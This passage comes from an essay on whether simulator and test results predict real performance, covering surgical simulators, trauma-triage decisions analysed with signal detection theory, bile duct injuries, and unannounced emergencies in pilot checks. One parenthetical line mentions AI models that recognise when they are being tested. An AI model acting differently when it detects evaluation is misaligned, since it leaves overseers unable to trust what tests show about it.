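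This is an impressive result for 20 hours of practice. But all 14 surgeons completed the programme, and the comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show whether those with higher simulator scores operated better. Blinded raters gave the experts an average of 50 points for technique and the newly trained surgeons 34.7, not far above the 31.1 of the surgeons without simulator training. The newly trained surgeons worked at nearly an expert's speed but with much weaker technique, so a hospital that judged them by speed alone would have overestimated their skill.

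The wider evidence for simulator training is good, at least for performance in the operating room. A review of 20 studies, 17 of them randomised, covered gallbladder removal and examinations of the gut with a flexible camera. Trainees who had first reached a set standard in the simulator got higher ratings and made fewer errors on patients than trainees without simulator practice. Most of the trials added the simulator to normal training, so some of the benefit may come from extra practice. Only two compared simulator practice alone with practice on patients. Practice on patients was better for examining the lower part of the bowel, and the two methods were equal for examining the whole bowel.

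The benefits of simulator training tend to be smaller for patients than in skills tests. *Technology-enhanced simulation for health professions education* (2011) pooled 609 studies that compared simulator training with no training. In standard deviations, where 1 is a large improvement, the effect was about 1.1 on skills in a test setting, about 0.8 on behaviour with patients and 0.5 on patient outcomes. An effect of 0.5 on patient outcomes would be worthwhile, but most of the studies tested the same people before and after training without a control group, so some of the improvement may be ordinary learning.

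Randomised trials in surgery support a more cautious conclusion. *The impact of surgical simulation on patient outcomes* (Meling and Meling, 2020) covers 19 trials, with a median of 22 participants. Simulator practice raised performance ratings in the operating room by about half a standard deviation. Only four trials measured patient outcomes after treatment, and one found a benefit. In that trial, by Zendejas and colleagues, residents practised parts of a hernia repair on a box trainer until they could finish in under two minutes twice in a row. Their patients had fewer complications and fewer overnight stays than patients of conventionally trained residents. Three months later, both groups had similar rates of groin pain and recurring hernias.

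The trials that found no benefit to patients were mostly too small to rule one out. McGaghie, Draycott and colleagues (2018) are more confident. In *Evaluating the Impact of Simulation on Translational Patient Outcomes*, they argue that simulation training improves patient care and even public health under the right conditions. Both views could be correct if those conditions are uncommon.

For certification, the most relevant question about training is whether it helps to require people to meet a standard. *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills* (Vermylen, Cohen and Cook, 2025) pooled studies that compared competency-based training, in which trainees must reach a defined level of competence instead of just completing a course, with other simulator training. Requiring competence had a large effect on skill but only small effects on behaviour in practice and on patients,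 and few studies measured either of the last two. This suggests that requiring a standard adds a lot to how well people perform procedures under test, and much less to how they work afterwards. Because the comparison groups also trained on simulators, these results don't show how much simulation itself helps patients.

A defender of FLS could reply that the test doesn't need to rank residents. If practising to a standard makes residents safer, then requiring everyone to meet it will protect patients by making residents practise. On this view, a low correlation between test scores and performance in the operating room doesn't count against the test. It may even be a sign of success, since a programme that brought everyone to the same high level would leave no differences to predict.

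This is a good argument for requiring the test, and probably the best one available, but it gives little reason to trust a particular person who has passed. A dexterous resident may pass with hardly any practice and so miss whatever else the training teaches.

### Ratings of real operations

Predicting a surgeon's technique with a simulator is useful only if technique affects patients. The best-known evidence that it does comes from real operations. Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) asked 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan to each submit one video of themselves performing a keyhole gastric bypass. At least 10 other surgeons rated the technique in each video without knowing whose it was. Complications occurred in 14.5 percent of patients treated by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, compared with 5.2 percent of those treated by the highest-rated quarter.

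That is a very large difference to find from a single video per surgeon, especially one the surgeon chose. But each quarter contained only five surgeons, and the study was observational, so the highly rated surgeons may also have had better teams or been better at deciding whom to operate on. All 20 surgeons were already in practice, so the study avoids the problem of comparing beginners with experts.

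The surgeons did not take a simulator test, so the result can't validate FLS or any other simulator. It does suggest that hospitals could limit a newly certified surgeon's authority until outside surgeons have rated videos of the surgeon's early operations. Ten raters for every video would be expensive, so hospitals would need to find out how few would be enough.

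## Telling judgment apart from skill

Premise 4 is that people who show better judgment in the simulator also show better judgment at work. The surgical studies can hardly test this premise, because most of them rated how residents handled instruments and tissue. A better test would follow the same people as they made a decision that takes no manual skill, many times in a simulator and many times at work.

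Emergency doctors sometimes have to decide whether to keep an injured patient or transfer them to a trauma centre, a hospital equipped for severe injuries. Trauma centres reduce deaths among the severely injured, yet 30 to 70 percent of severely injured patients who first arrive at other hospitals stay there. Deciding whether to transfer a patient takes no manual skill, so a doctor who gets it wrong has usually misjudged the patient or the need for a transfer.

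### Hits, misses and thresholds

Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues (2012), in *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, analysed this decision with signal detection theory, a method for studying yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. It sorts decisions into four outcomes:

| | Severe injury | Minor injury |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor transfers the patient | Hit | False alarm |
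| Doctor keeps the patient | Miss | Correct rejection |

The theory assumes that each patient gives the doctor an impression of severity, somewhere on a line from trivial to grave. Severe injuries usually look worse than minor ones, but the two groups overlap because some badly hurt patients look well at first. Sensitivity is how well a particular doctor can tell the two groups apart, represented by the distance between them on the line. The decision threshold is the point on the line above which the doctor transfers the patient.

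If a doctor transfers a share h of severe patients and a share f of minor ones, then

sensitivity = ln(h / (1 − h)) − ln(f / (1 − f))

threshold = −ln(f / (1 − f))

Take three invented doctors:

| Doctor | Severe patients transferred | Minor patients transferred | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.41 |
| B | 70% | 10% | 3.04 | 2.20 |
| C | 90% | 30% | 3.04 | 0.85 |

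A and B miss the same number of severe injuries, but B is much better at telling severe injuries from minor ones. C is as good at this as B, but B needs stronger signs of severe injury before transferring a patient. A threshold equal to half the sensitivity is neutral, because the doctor then misses severe injuries at the same rate as they transfer minor ones. By that standard, B leans towards keeping patients and C towards transferring them.

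The distinction matters for improving a doctor's decisions. Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues link sensitivity to knowledge and rules of thumb, and thresholds to attitudes, incentives and hospital norms. A course on recognising injuries might help A but would do little for B.

### Forty-five emergency doctors

Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare doctors' decisions in a simulation with their decisions about real patients (*Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*). They invited 180 emergency doctors from the non-trauma centres of a health system in western Pennsylvania. Sixty agreed to take part, 45 used the simulation, and 38 of those had usable patient records.

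The online simulation lasted 45 minutes and gave each doctor 13 patients with severe injuries, 13 with minor injuries and 10 with other complaints as distractions. Vital signs changed every ten seconds, and severely injured patients could die if the doctor did nothing. Doctors could order tests, choose from 25 interventions or consult a specialist before deciding where the patient should go. On average, they finished about 20 of the 26 injury cases. Their decisions were consistent across cases of the same type, with a reliability of 0.80 for minor injuries and 0.86 for severe ones.

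To compare simulation scores with real work, the researchers took patient records from January 2021 to October 2024 and used diagnosis codes to score how badly each patient was hurt. Most of these patients arrived before the simulation took place, so the study shows whether simulation scores match past work rather than predict later work.

Across the whole group, sensitivity in the simulation did not correlate with sensitivity in practice. Among doctors who saw at least ten severe injuries a year, the correlation was 0.46 (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.76). Among doctors who saw fewer, it was −0.26 (−0.87 to 0.50). The researchers had planned this split in advance, which makes the positive result more believable than if they had searched for a group in which the simulation worked. Thresholds did not correlate reliably in any group, and the correlation for all the doctors together was 0.22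 (−0.12 to 0.51).

A true correlation of 0.3 lies inside all three of those intervals, so the results don't establish that sensitivity carries over from the simulator for busy doctors while thresholds don't carry over at all. The researchers had planned for 64 doctors and got 38. If the true correlation between thresholds were 0.3, a study of 38 doctors would find a significant result less than half the time.

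Luck may also explain why the correlation appeared only among the busier doctors. A typical doctor in the study saw nine severely injured patients a year and transferred two, or about 34 patients and eight transfers over the whole period of the records. With numbers that small, chance alone would shift the doctor's measured sensitivity by about 0.4 in either direction, while the middle half of the doctors ranged only from 1.9 to 2.72. For doctors who saw even fewer severe injuries, it may be hard to tell from the records who was good at recognising them.

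An earlier test of the same decision did worse. Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2014), in *Validating a vignette-based instrument to study physician decision making in trauma triage*, gave doctors written cases. Trauma surgeons failed to transfer 13 percent of the severe cases and emergency doctors 70 percent, so the test separated the two groups. But among 28 emergency doctors, error rates on the written cases did not correlate with error rates in practice (−0.17 for failing to transfer severe injuries and −0.03 for transferring minor ones). The earlier example of students and surgeons had the same pattern.

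### The same doctors at work

In the 2026 simulation, doctors transferred 84 percent of severe cases and 37 percent of minor ones. As an illustration, the formulas can be applied to these group figures:

sensitivity = ln(0.84 / 0.16) − ln(0.37 / 0.63) = 1.66 + 0.53 ≈ 2.2

threshold = −ln(0.37 / 0.63) ≈ 0.5

In practice, the median doctor transferred 2 of 9 severely injured patients a year and 15 of 579 with minor injuries:

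sensitivity = ln(2 / 7) − ln(15 / 564) = −1.25 + 3.63 ≈ 2.4

threshold = −ln(15 / 564) ≈ 3.6

Unlike the figures above, the results reported by Mohan, Switzer and colleagues are medians of values calculated for each doctor. The median for how well doctors told severe injuries from minor ones was 1.9 in the simulation and 2.44 in practice. The median for how strong the signs had to be before they transferred a patient was 0.47 in the simulation and 3.38 in practice. By either calculation, the doctors told severe injuries from minor ones about equally well in both settings, but they wanted far stronger signs before transferring a real patient.

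Severe injuries were much more common in the simulator than at work. Half of the simulated injury cases were severe, compared with about 1 in 65 in practice. This difference could help explain why doctors transferred nearly every severe case in the simulator but fewer than a quarter of them at work, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that their judgment failed to carry over.

Suppose a sign is ten times as likely in a severe injury as in a minor one. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sign multiplies the odds of a severe injury by ten. In the simulator, the odds start at 13 to 13 and rise to 10 to 1, a 91 percent chance. In practice, they start at 9 to 579 and rise to 90 to 579, a chance of about 13 percent. A doctor who treats a simulated patient and a real patient with the same sign differently may be reasoning well.

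Whether a 13 percent chance justifies a transfer depends on the costs of each mistake. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out how to find the threshold with the best expected result, by weighting the value of each of the four outcomes by its probability. It follows that a doctor should transfer when

L > (minor cases / severe cases) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

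where L is how many times likelier the signs are in a severe injury than in a minor one, and each cost is measured against the right decision. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, signs with an L above 0.25 are enough in the simulator, but in practice L must be above 16. The sign in the example, with an L of 10, calls for a transfer in the simulator and not at work.

The group figures even suggest that doctors were in one sense readier to transfer real patients. With the curves that the study's formulas assume, L for a patient exactly at the threshold is

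L = h(1 − h) / (f(1 − f))

This comes to about 0.58 in the simulator and 6.8 in practice. After allowing for how common severe injuries were in each setting, the borderline patient had about a 37 percent chance of a severe injury in the simulator and about a 10 percent chance in practice. This estimate is rough because it treats a group of different doctors as one. But it suggests that the doctors used a higher threshold in practice because severe injuries were rarer there, and that they raised it less than the rarity alone would justify.

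None of this shows that the doctors were right to keep so many severely injured patients. According to Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues, the American College of Surgeons recommends transferring 95 percent of patients with moderate to severe injuries, even if up to half of all transfers have only minor injuries. The median doctor transferred 22 percent of severely injured patients, and 15 of that doctor's 17 transfers had minor injuries. Lowering the threshold for transfer would increase the share of severely injured patients transferred, but also the share of transfers with minor injuries. To meet both targets with so few severe cases, a doctor would need a sensitivity of about 7.1, roughly three times what these doctors showed.

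In the simulator, a doctor could meet both targets by transferring every injured patient, because exactly half of them were severely injured. A certifying body that used the guideline targets as its pass mark would therefore pass a doctor who exercised no judgment.

### Do rare cases really change people's thresholds?

In laboratory studies, people set a much stricter threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for a target, such as a weapon in a simulated bag, that was either rare or present about half the time. Thresholds were stricter by 1.80 standard deviations when targets were rare, but sensitivity did not change reliably (0.13, with an interval of −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in threshold,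 so publication bias may have inflated the average, but the bias would have to be severe to account for the whole shift.

The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Emergency doctors seldom get such prompt feedback, so the laboratory figure may overstate their shift. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that without feedback, rarity can even make people more lenient.

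Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. They added them slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all the images showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the laboratory, so the laboratory result understated their clinical miss rate by more than half.

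The false alarm rate moved the other way, from 20 percent in the clinic to 27 percent in the laboratory, though this difference could be due to chance. By the formulas above, the threshold was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.0 in the laboratory, which is consistent with rarity making the radiologists stricter. But sensitivity was also lower in the clinic, at 2.2 against 3.0. With only 50 cancers, that gap may be due to chance, or the radiologists may have looked harder when they knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues think motivation was, if anything, higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

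### Why doctors' thresholds might not match

Rarity can explain why the average threshold rose between the simulator and the hospital, but it can't by itself explain why individual doctors' thresholds didn't correlate across the two settings. If three doctors have thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in the simulator and 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8 at work, every threshold has risen by 3.1 and the correlation is still perfect. Rarity would weaken the correlation only if some doctors adjusted to it more than others.

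The hospital may matter more. In the 2012 study by Mohan and colleagues, doctors at hospitals without ties to a trauma centre had higher thresholds than doctors at hospitals with such ties. If a doctor's threshold at work depends partly on how easy it is to get a patient accepted elsewhere, a simulator that gives everyone the same hospital will miss that influence, and so could not predict the threshold well.

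The 2026 simulation also made transfers unusually easy. A previous version had offered about 250 options for tests and treatment, and Mohan, Switzer and colleagues cut these to 25 so that doctors could get through more cases. They suspect this removed some of the friction of a real decision. A doctor who readily transfers simulated patients may hesitate when a transfer means more work in the middle of a busy shift.

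Scoring, as well as rarity, can make doctors look reluctant. In the 2012 study, which used written cases and a national sample, half of the cases were also severe, but the median doctor handled only 20 percent of those correctly, mainly because the researchers counted delaying a transfer for more scans as an error. Two tests of the same decision can therefore lead to very different conclusions about doctors' judgment.

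Scoring doctors against patient records may also be unfair to some of them. A doctor who follows the guidelines and transfers a patient quickly, without further scans, may leave a record that lists fewer injuries than the patient had. The researchers would then score a correct transfer as a false alarm.

Mohan, Switzer and colleagues conclude that the simulation is good enough for developing and testing ways to improve doctors' diagnoses, but that it can't yet replace assessment at work. That seems right. The study is weak evidence that premise 4 holds for sensitivity, and it doesn't settle whether the premise holds for thresholds.

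*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* reports a more encouraging result. It compared 41 readers' scores on a standard test with how much their cancer detection rates in real screening changed around that time. Readers who caught more of the cancers in the test tended to improve more at work (correlation 0.69), but those who cleared more of the healthy women tended to improve less (−0.53). A low threshold for flagging a scan would produce both results, since it leads readers to catch more cancers and raise more false alarms. Thresholds may therefore carry over from the test to real work, at least for reading images, although a reader's detection rate can improve and still be poor.

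A test in which severe cases are as rare as they are at work would take a long time. At 1 in 65, a test would need about 650 cases to include ten severe injuries, and at 2.6 minutes each, the average in the 2026 simulation, that would take 28 hours. It would be quicker to measure each part of the decision where it is easiest to measure. A simulator with many severe cases can show how well a doctor recognises them, while a hospital's records contain plenty of minor injuries and can show how readily the doctor transfers those. Where the work consists of reading images, managers could also add known cases to the ordinary workload, as Evans and colleagues suggest.

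### Cutting the wrong duct

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and leave the common bile duct, which carries bile to the gut. In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, the analysis of 252 injuries mentioned earlier, Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) attributed 97 percent of the injuries to a visual illusion and 3 percent to poor technique. In the most common type, which made up 61 percent of the cases, the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct and deliberately cut it.

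The researchers worked from surgeons' notes, X-rays and 22 videos of the operations. They classed an injury as misperception if the surgeon deliberately cut one duct thinking it was another, or damaged an unseen duct thinking it was a safe distance away. They classed it as an error of knowledge or decision-making if the surgeon had departed from the standard plan or should not have attempted a keyhole operation, and as an error of skill if the surgeon had worked clumsily. In the videos, there was little bleeding and the surgeons separated the tissues cleanly. Several of them would probably have scored well on a form that rates handling.

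Way and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to misperception rather than poor judgment. But if judgment includes deciding what the situation is, a surgeon who mistakes one duct for another has made an error of judgment, even if most colleagues would have made the same mistake.

The 97 percent figure deserves some caution because it depends on the researchers' definitions, which count almost any confident cut through the wrong duct as misperception. The researchers also studied only operations that had gone wrong, so they couldn't compare these surgeons' technique with that of surgeons who avoided injuries. Skill also affects what a surgeon can see. Poor exposure of the anatomy contributed to about two-thirds of cases of another type of injury, which made up 22 percent of the total. A surgeon who is better at clearing tissue away gets better evidence about which duct is which, so even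 a perfect record of the surgeon's decisions would partly reflect skill.

Surgeons took routine X-rays of the bile ducts in 60 of the operations, and 43 of the X-rays showed the injury, but the surgeons read only nine of those correctly. When surgeons took an X-ray because they already suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases. Some of those injuries were probably more obvious to begin with, but surgeons also seem to need much stronger evidence to notice an injury when they expect a normal X-ray.

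In *Influence of Confirmation Bias on Intra-Operative Identification of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Stewart and Way studied 280 bile duct injuries and counted how many abnormalities the surgeon had noted in each operation. Surgeons recognised none of the injuries when they had noted nothing unusual, 16 percent when they had noted one abnormality, 33 percent with two and 74 percent with three. They attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes.

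Rarity offers a less damning explanation for part of it. Way and colleagues estimate that surgeons injure a bile duct in about 1 in 1,000 of these operations. If an abnormality is ten times as likely when the surgeon has the wrong duct, one abnormality raises the chance of an injury to only 1 percent. Two independent ones raise it to 9 percent, and three to 50 percent. A surgeon who shrugs off a single oddity will nearly always be right. (It is also possible that surgeons who had recognised an injury then looked for more abnormalities and wrote them down.)

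But being nearly always right is a poor standard here, because an X-ray is a minor burden compared with a severed bile duct. The surgeon should check even when the chance of a mistake is far below 50 percent. On this interpretation, many of the surgeons who missed an injury had set their threshold for checking too high, and a test in which they only named the ducts in a clear picture would not have revealed this.

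### Testing when to stop

Some researchers have built tests that measure surgeons' decisions separately from their technique. *Measuring intra-operative decision-making during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, by Madani, Watanabe and colleagues, describes a web-based test for gallbladder removal. They developed it because existing assessments of such decisions depended too much on the rater and the situation. *Measuring Decision-Making During Thyroidectomy*, by Madani, Gornitsky and colleagues, describes a similar test for thyroid surgery, in which a bad decision can injure the nerve to the voice box. These tests bear much more directly on premise 4 than a box trainer does. To establish the premise, researchers would need to compare surgeons' scores with their decisions in later operations, and there seems to be little published evidence comparing the two.

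The decisions most worth testing are when to stop, when to switch from keyhole to open surgery, and when to call for help. An examiner could show surgeons recordings of difficult gallbladder operations and ask at several points whether they would continue. Some recordings would need to show operations in which continuing was right, because otherwise a surgeon who always stopped would get full marks. In practice, that habit would leave patients with larger wounds and slower recoveries.

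The test should also separate deciding to stop from recognising what has gone wrong. In 33 of the operations that Way and colleagues studied, the surgeon switched to open surgery because it was hard to see, and found the injury in only six of those cases. These surgeons had recognised that the operation was difficult, but most still misread the anatomy.

Hospitals could check such a test against their own records by comparing each surgeon's threshold in the test with how often that surgeon switched to open surgery or called in a colleague, after allowing for how difficult the cases were. Both happen far more often than bile duct injuries, so this would require many fewer operations than a study of injuries. A surgeon who rarely does either may be very good or overconfident, so the hospitals would also need to know how that surgeon's patients fared.

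## Expected and unexpected emergencies

Many of the surgeons who cut the wrong duct did not realise that anything was wrong. A pilot taking a traditional US simulator check rarely has that problem, because a pilot who knows the fixed list of manoeuvres expects an engine to fail and knows what the examiner wants to see. On an ordinary flight, the pilot must notice that something has changed and work out what it is before choosing a procedure and carrying it out. A candidate who knows the syllabus can mostly skip those first two steps, which are a large part of judgment.

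### Surprise and startle

Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. Startle is a fast bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, in which the muscles jerk and the heart races. Either can happen without the other. A pilot who knows a loud bang is coming may still jump, and a pilot whose autopilot quietly changes mode may be surprised without being startled.

Surprise seems to be more common than startle. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, searched a US database of incident reports and found 4,361 that mentioned surprise and 583 that mentioned startle. They note that most surprises in flight are harmless. But a surprised pilot has to correct a mistaken understanding of the situation before choosing what to do, which takes time and effort.

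Startle takes up attention too. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 professional pilots fly eight simulator scenarios, six of which included an event such as a lightning strike or shifting cargo. While flying, the pilots listened to numbers and pressed a button once for odd and twice for even. Those who felt more startled by an event responded more slowly, by about 0.05 seconds for each point on a five-point scale. How surprised they felt made no significant difference to their response time.

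Surprise may still be harmful. The analysis compared pilots' reactions to the same event, which removed most of the variation in surprise because some events surprised nearly everyone. Sorting numbers also doesn't require a pilot to work out what has gone wrong with the aeroplane, which is where surprise should matter most.

### The same emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots, nine captains and nine first officers, in a 747 simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the study, all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had practised in training. When the same emergencies arose in ways they had not seen before, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

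The emergencies in Kinney's University of Otago thesis, *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise* (2018), were a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. In the unfamiliar versions, the pilots' responses varied more, and some pilots could not identify what was happening.

An examiner who relied on a standard check, and so saw only the familiar versions, would have passed all 18 pilots without being able to tell which of them would struggle later.

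Kinney criticises the experiment for putting a confederate of the researchers in the other seat who acted only when asked. A first officer would find it strange to fly with such a passive captain. This may have made the pilots' performance worse than it would be with a real colleague, but it doesn't explain why they did well in the familiar versions, unless help from a colleague matters more when the problem is unclear. (It may well.)

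It is also possible that the unfamiliar versions were harder to fly. To find out how much surprise matters, researchers need to give pilots the same emergency with and without warning.

### One stall, with and without warning

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tested 20 airline pilots. After a briefing on the recovery procedure, the pilots practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, so the pilot has to lower the nose. Each pilot then faced the same new stall twice, with a strong tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

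The researchers warned the pilots that one of the two stalls would happen when they passed a landmark. Before the other, they misled the pilots into believing that the stall exercises were over and that they were now taking part in a study of illusions about the aeroplane's motion. Just as this surprise stall began, the researchers asked them to rate how sick they felt, using a scale displayed next to the throttles. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

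The researchers used the simulator's data to check four parts of the recovery procedure:

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who met it when warned | Pilots who met it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic thrust first | 11 | 6 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 | 6 |
| Lower the nose enough, and raise it gently enough, to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

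No pilot met more of the criteria when surprised than when warned. The average time to the first response was 4.1 seconds when pilots were surprised, compared with 2.0 seconds when they were warned.

If an examiner had passed every pilot who began by lowering the nose, 16 would have passed when warned. Only six began that way when surprised, so at least 10 of the 16 would have failed the same test without the warning.

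A general drop in performance would not by itself refute premise 3, since the best pilots in an announced check might still be the best in a surprise, and an airline could raise the pass mark to allow for the drop. But the drop varied between pilots. Six met as many criteria when surprised as when warned, while five met three fewer. Those five must have met at least three of the four criteria when warned, above the average of 2.3, and at most one when surprised, no higher than the average of 1. An announced check would therefore have rated some of the pilots worst affected by surprise among the best. Each pilot flew each version only once, so some of this change in ranking is probably due to luck.

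### How bad were the recoveries?

All 20 pilots recovered without a dramatic loss of height or excessive speed, and Landman and colleagues judged the pilots' overall performance adequate. The criteria were also strict about the order of actions. One surprised pilot pushed the nose fully down but failed the second criterion because they rolled hard to level the wings at the same time.

Still, the surprised pilots lost an average of 1,693 feet, compared with 1,508 when warned. The extra 185 feet would matter little at cruising height. But if the aeroplane had stalled 1,600 feet above the ground, a pilot who lost 1,508 feet would have recovered with about 90 feet to spare, while one who lost 1,693 would have hit the ground.

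Distraction may have caused some of the delay, because the pilots were looking away from their instruments when the surprise stall began. Kinney argues that this makes it impossible to attribute the worse performance to startle. The objection is fair against a theory about startle or surprise, but it matters less for certification, because an announced check leaves out both the distraction and the surprise. Pilots on real flights also look away from their instruments, and several told the researchers that the distraction was realistic.

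A more serious objection is that the pilots had not fully learned the procedure. Even when warned, only nine used the trim correctly, and Landman and colleagues accept that full proficiency might protect pilots from the effects of surprise. The 747 pilots are some evidence against this, since they handled the familiar emergencies correctly but still struggled with the unfamiliar ones.

An earlier US study, described by Kinney, had similar results. Researchers trained pilots until they were proficient in handling two kinds of stall, then used a tailwind to stall the aeroplane during an approach, when the pilots were expecting a different event later in the flight. Only 22 percent applied the correct procedure, although 73 percent had done so at their first attempt in training. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, an FAA paper, reports that fewer than half of the pilots kept the nose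 down until the stall warning stopped. However, the researchers did not test the same stall on pilots who had been told to expect it, so it may have been harder for reasons other than surprise.

PsyPost's *Eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot's cockpit scan* describes two mistakes pilots made during an unexpected stall. Some wrongly reduced power. They spent longer looking at the flight instruments, perhaps because they knew something was wrong but misdiagnosed it. Others didn't lower the nose. They looked less at the instruments that show height and rate of descent, and may not have noticed the problem at all. All of the pilots lowered the nose when they expected the stall, so an examiner who announced it would have seen neither mistake.

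### Does varied practice help?

Experience alone may not be enough to handle an unexpected emergency. Kinney cites research by McKinney and Davis on US Air Force accident reports, in which pilots with more flying hours had better handled emergencies they had practised in full, but not emergencies that were partly new. These flights all ended in accidents, so they provide little evidence about experienced pilots who coped with something new and landed safely. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, pilots with more flying hours did slow down less on the number task (a correlation of −0.60).

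A later Dutch experiment compared predictable and varied practice for pilots. The researchers divided 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten, mostly at random, but moved three to balance the groups' experience. Both groups flew 14 practice runs in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, and in each run an engine or the rudder failed. The predictable group knew what would fail and repeated the same runs in blocks. At the start of each new pair of runs, the varied group knew only that something would fail, and the researchers mixed the failures together and changed their timing, the wind and sometimes the side affected.

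The pilots then took off from an unfamiliar airport without knowing what would happen. One engine gradually lost more than half its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway. Of the ten in the predictable group, two landed on the runway, four landed somewhere else and four lost control of the aeroplane.

This is a very large difference after about half an hour of flying practice. Each group had only ten pilots, so the true size of the difference is uncertain, and the test came too soon after practice to show how long the benefit lasts. But the experiment is especially useful for thinking about checks, because the pilots also did things that an ordinary examiner might have graded.

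During practice, the predictable group tended to identify failures sooner because they knew what was coming. An instructor judging by speed of identification would have preferred this group, which later did much worse. Both groups also landed in a crosswind with a rudder failure that the researchers had announced. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they had to work the controls, so a check of their handling could easily have missed the difference between them.

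The pilots also faced a surprise unrelated to their practice, a faulty airspeed indicator. The varied group did not do significantly better on this test, and the pilots in both groups who identified the fault took about two minutes on average. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots how an aeroplane behaves with unequal thrust, without making them much better at handling surprises in general. As with the anaesthetists, coping well with one unexpected failure does not show that a pilot would cope with a different one.

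### From a surprise in the simulator to a surprise in flight

All of these experiments compare one simulated event with another. They show that a predictable check can overstate a pilot's readiness, but they don't measure how much performance in a real emergency would differ from performance in the check.

Real emergencies could be worse than the surprise conditions. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) point out in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the FAA, that it is hard to truly startle people in a simulator. In the study by Landman and colleagues, pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in the unannounced stall, but they were not significantly more anxious than in the announced one, and their heart rates rose by about the same amount in both. They were in no danger, and they had practised stalls within the hour, whereas an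 airline pilot may have last practised them months ago.

However, those pilots flew alone in an unfamiliar simulator. An airline pilot knows the aeroplane well and has a colleague who may notice what the pilot misses. Surprise probably makes performance worse in real flight too, but the drop from 16 pilots to six isn't a reliable estimate of how much.

### Can a licensing test be surprising and fair?

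Regulators have accepted that training should include surprise. In 2013, the UN's aviation agency recommended varying the type and timing of events, and Chen and colleagues note that the US and European regulators have included startle and surprise in their framework for training pilots to recover from upsets. The fixed list in the traditional US check is harder to give up, because pilots whose careers depend on a test can reasonably expect to be tested alike.

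Hancock and colleagues note that training for the unknown is difficult because anything pilots have trained for is no longer unknown. That difficulty applies to failures nobody has imagined, but a test can surprise pilots with a familiar one, as Landman and colleagues did with an ordinary stall. Examiners could give every candidate the same stall, at the same height and with the same loss of speed, and vary only what happens beforehand. Some differences in difficulty would remain, but this test would be much easier to keep fair than one that used a set of different emergencies.

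It would be harder to keep the test surprising. Landman and colleagues had to deceive the pilots, and an airline that did this every six months would soon have pilots who didn't believe any briefing. Word would also get round that the check contains a hidden stall. (Developers of AI agents have a related problem with models that recognise tests.)

One solution is to include flights on which nothing goes wrong. If every simulated flight contains an emergency, a pilot is right to treat the first odd reading as the start of one, much as doctors were right to transfer patients more readily in a simulator where half the injuries were severe. But uneventful flights take up a lot of examination time. If one flight in four contains an emergency and each flight takes half an hour, an examiner needs about eight hours to see four emergencies. Adding minor faults and harmless distractions would take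 less time and also make pilots less certain about what is coming, but it would probably be less effective.

Examiners would also have to decide what counts as a pass. In the 2017 experiment, all 20 surprised pilots recovered safely, but only 30 percent began the recovery in the prescribed way. Requiring the prescribed start would fail 14 working airline pilots who got the aeroplane back under control, while requiring only a safe recovery would pass all 20. A standard based on height lost might be a sensible compromise, since losing height matters near the ground and pilots wouldn't be penalised for doing two correct things at once.

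Testing people on recognising emergencies is fair only if someone has taught them how. Geven, one of the researchers who tested the 747 pilots, said that people need to learn these skills. Airlines could therefore start by using unannounced events in training, where a poor result leads to more practice instead of a lost licence. They could record the grades and later compare them with the same pilots' performance on the line. If those grades predicted line performance better than grades from announced events did, the case for putting surprises in the check itself would be much stronger.

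## What people can do under test and what they usually do

Premise 5 is that people do at work what they did under test. Most ordinary flights are not graded, but a pilot in a simulator test knows that an examiner is watching and will probably fly as carefully as possible until the session ends, even if a stall comes unannounced.

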